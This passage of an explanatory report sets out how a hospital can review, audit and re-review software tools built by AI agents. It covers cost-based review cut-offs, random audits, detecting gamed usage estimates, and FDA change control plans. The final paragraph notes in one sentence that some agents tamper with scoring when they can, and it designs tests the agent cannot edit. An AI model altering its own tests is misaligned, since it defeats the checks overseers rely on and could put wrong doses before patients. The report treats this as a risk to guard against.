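| 100 times | 160 (40%) | 480 | $90 |

Lowering the cut-off from 1,111 runs to 500 doubles the review work, and each extra review takes more time than it saves. Raising it to 5,000 frees 60 hours a week but misses 20 tools that were worth reviewing.

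If a hospital keeps the line at 1,111 runs but has only 90 reviewer hours a week, it will fall behind by ten tools a week. After a year, 520 tools will be waiting, and a new one will join a queue about 17 weeks long. Few nurses will wait that long for a calculator they could use today. It is better to raise the line openly or shorten the reviews, and to keep the full three hours for the most dangerous tools. Reviewers should start with the tools where each hour prevents the most loss, so a one-hour review that prevents $1,500 of loss should come before a six-hour review that prevents $3,000.

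The hospital will need to redo this calculation often. According to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, the number of AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025. The number of agent-built tools on a ward could grow much faster, because they don't need the company and application that each of those devices needed.

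### Random audits below the line

With 40 of the 400 weekly tools above the line, 360 go into use without a full review. Some will be below the line by mistake, because the builder misunderstood the grid, described the tool wrongly or didn't foresee how people would use it. To estimate how many, the hospital can pick about six at random each week, or about 300 a year. An auditor opens each tool, looks at its logs, asks a user what they do with the output, and places it in a tier without seeing the one it was first given. At half an hour each, this takes about three hours a week, the same as one full review.

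If the auditors find no misplaced tools in a year, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% by the surgeons' formula. The hospital puts 18,720 tools a year below the line, so up to 187 could be misplaced. If the auditors recognise only 60% of the misplaced tools they look at, the limit rises to about 1.7%, or 312 tools. If they find three misplaced tools, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%. A month of audits covers about 26 tools, and finding none misplaced rules out only rates above 11%, so a sudden change in how people place tools could take months to show up.

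Random audits measure how well the hospital places tools above or below the line, but they are unlikely to catch a single dangerous tool. If one of the year's 18,720 tools could kill a patient, the chance that it is among the 300 audited is 1.6%. The hospital also needs an agent to search the code of every tool below the line for drug names, payment functions or stored passwords. This search can't replace the random audits, because it finds only the kinds of problem that somebody thought to look for.

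Auditors can also give a few of the sampled tools a full review. Over time, the results would replace the guesses for p and d with the hospital's own figures. Reviews of tools above the cut-off can't provide these figures alone, because those tools may have different faults from the ones below it.

### Clustering just under the line

If builders estimate how often people will run their tools, the hospital can check those estimates for gaming. If the estimates are honest, the number of tools should fall gradually as the estimates rise. If 60 tools have estimates between 1,000 and 1,100 runs and only five have estimates between 1,112 and 1,212, some builders are probably choosing a number that avoids review. People also like round numbers, so the hospital should compare the cluster at 1,000 with those at 500 and 2,000 before it suspects anyone.

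Economists have studied a cluster of this kind among French companies. For years, French law required companies with 50 or more employees to set up a profit-sharing scheme and organise elections for a works council, a staff body with its own budget. In tax returns, the number of companies peaked at 48 or 49 employees and fell sharply at 50. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used the distribution of company sizes to estimate that such rules cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. On that reading, many companies were staying small to avoid the rules.

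Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, rebuilt each company's size from social security records, which list every employee and are hard to falsify. The peak at 49 disappeared, which suggests that many companies had instead grown past the line and reported that they hadn't.

The details make an innocent explanation unlikely. Well below the line, about half of companies declared fewer employees than the records showed, perhaps because they counted carelessly. Near 50 employees, the share rose to about 70%. Companies with 50 employees were unusually likely to understate their size by exactly one, and companies with 51 by exactly two, which brought both to 49. The pattern was still visible in companies more than 20 employees over the line.

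Under-reporting also seems to have helped companies avoid the legal duty to have a works council. The share of companies with a council jumped from about 25% to 60% at a declared size of 50 employees. There was no such jump at a recorded size of 50, although the legal duty depended on a measure much closer to the recorded size. Companies risked little, because the declared number generally did not affect their taxes and the tax authorities did not check it.

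A cluster alone therefore can't show whether people changed what they did or only what they reported. Askenazy and colleagues could tell the difference because they had a second figure that the companies did not control. A hospital can get one from the tool's run counter. If a builder estimated 1,000 runs and the counter shows 4,000, the tool needs a review, whether the builder was dishonest or just forecast poorly. Many underestimates, all just below the cut-off, would suggest dishonesty.

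Some builders will have legitimate reasons for staying below the cut-off. For example, programming a script to stop after 1,000 runs limits the harm it can do. Making three copies and expecting 900 runs from each does not, so the hospital should add up the runs of all the copies. It should also audit tools just below the cut-off more often than the rest, perhaps one in five instead of one in sixty.

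### When to place a tool again

A tool's correct tier can change within a few months. The hospital should reassess the tier after any of five kinds of change, because each can alter a term in the cost rule.

| Change | Main effect | How the hospital can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Changed code | The error rate (p) may rise | The file no longer matches the approved copy |
| A new model underneath | The error rate (p) may rise | The model's version number changes, or stored test questions get different answers |
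| New users | More runs (n), and perhaps more errors that nobody catches (a) | Someone signs in from a new ward or profession |
| New permissions | Each error can do more damage (L) | The list of files and accounts the tool can reach gets longer |
| Use inside another tool | A program may act on every error (a) | Requests come from software instead of a person |

The last change is easy to overlook because the tool stays the same, and IMDRF's rule on modules does not account for it. If another agent starts sending the stockroom script's orders automatically, the share of errors that take effect rises from 30% to 100%, and the break-even point falls from 1,111 runs to 333.

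If every change needed a new review, reviewers would soon have no time for new tools. The FDA has dealt with a similar problem in AI-enabled devices, whose makers want to retrain them on new data. Under a predetermined change control plan, the agency approves certain future changes when it approves the device. The maker can then make those changes without another application. The December 2024 edition of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes three parts:

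- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for making and testing the change, including the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will control the risks

The FDA recommends that a maker's plan for changing its software contain a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. In one hypothetical example, software that analyses skin lesions works with a particular camera. The plan allows the maker to add smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum, as long as the software performs well enough on them. Adding a heat-sensing camera needs a new application because that change isn't in the plan. A version for patients also needs a new application, even though it would analyse lesions in the same way, because the original users were healthcare providers.

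In another example, the plan lets the maker of an intensive care alarm retrain the software to reduce false alarms if it still detects nearly as many emergencies as the original. After retraining, the maker finds that the software can also predict an emergency before it begins. The maker can't advertise this without a new application, because nobody agreed in advance how to test a prediction. A plan covers the method as well as the change. In a third example, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but has to test it against a different reference standard, so the update no longer follows the plan.

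Comparing each update with the original version matters because small losses add up. If a tool catches 90% of errors and each update may lose one percentage point against the previous version, it could be catching only 80% after ten updates. Applying the same one-point limit against the original would stop this at the second update.

Makers have begun to use these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data had not been used to train it. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. But such plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found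 them in 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI-enabled devices that the agency authorised in 2024.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the FDA's updated guidance from August 2025 includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application. A hospital could use a much shorter version with two questions: does the plan list the change, and did the changed tool pass the agreed tests? If either answer is no, someone reassesses where the tool falls.

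Plans are harder to write for tools that send questions to an outside language model, because the model's developer can change it without asking anyone. The new model may be better on average but still refuse requests that the old one answered, or format its answers in a way the rest of the tool can't read. According to Covington, the FDA asks in its August 2026 discussion paper how device makers can detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts and technical controls. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version and be told of changes. It had earlier asked the FDA whether a nightly performance test would be enough to catch an unannounced change. The FDA has not settled these questions, but it aims to draft guidance on generative AI during the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots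 next year*.

A hospital can run nightly tests without waiting for the FDA. A tool that summarises messages from patients could process the same 30 invented messages every night, including one that mentions chest pain. If the summary leaves out the chest pain, the tool stops and its owner gets an alert. The ward's dose calculator doesn't need nightly tests because it runs as ordinary code, but it should be tested whenever an agent edits that code.

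For the calculator, a pharmacist could approve a one-page plan during the first review. The plan might allow an agent to change the layout, or update a drug's strength when the pharmacy changes supplier, as long as the new version gives the correct doses in 50 stored cases. Whenever a strength changes, the pharmacist would work out the new correct doses. The agent could run the tests in seconds, but it should not be able to edit the cases or the correct doses, since some agents tamper with scoring when they can. The plan would not cover new drugs, use with children, or a connection to the bedside monitor. A nurse who wants one of those changes would have to go back to the pharmacist.
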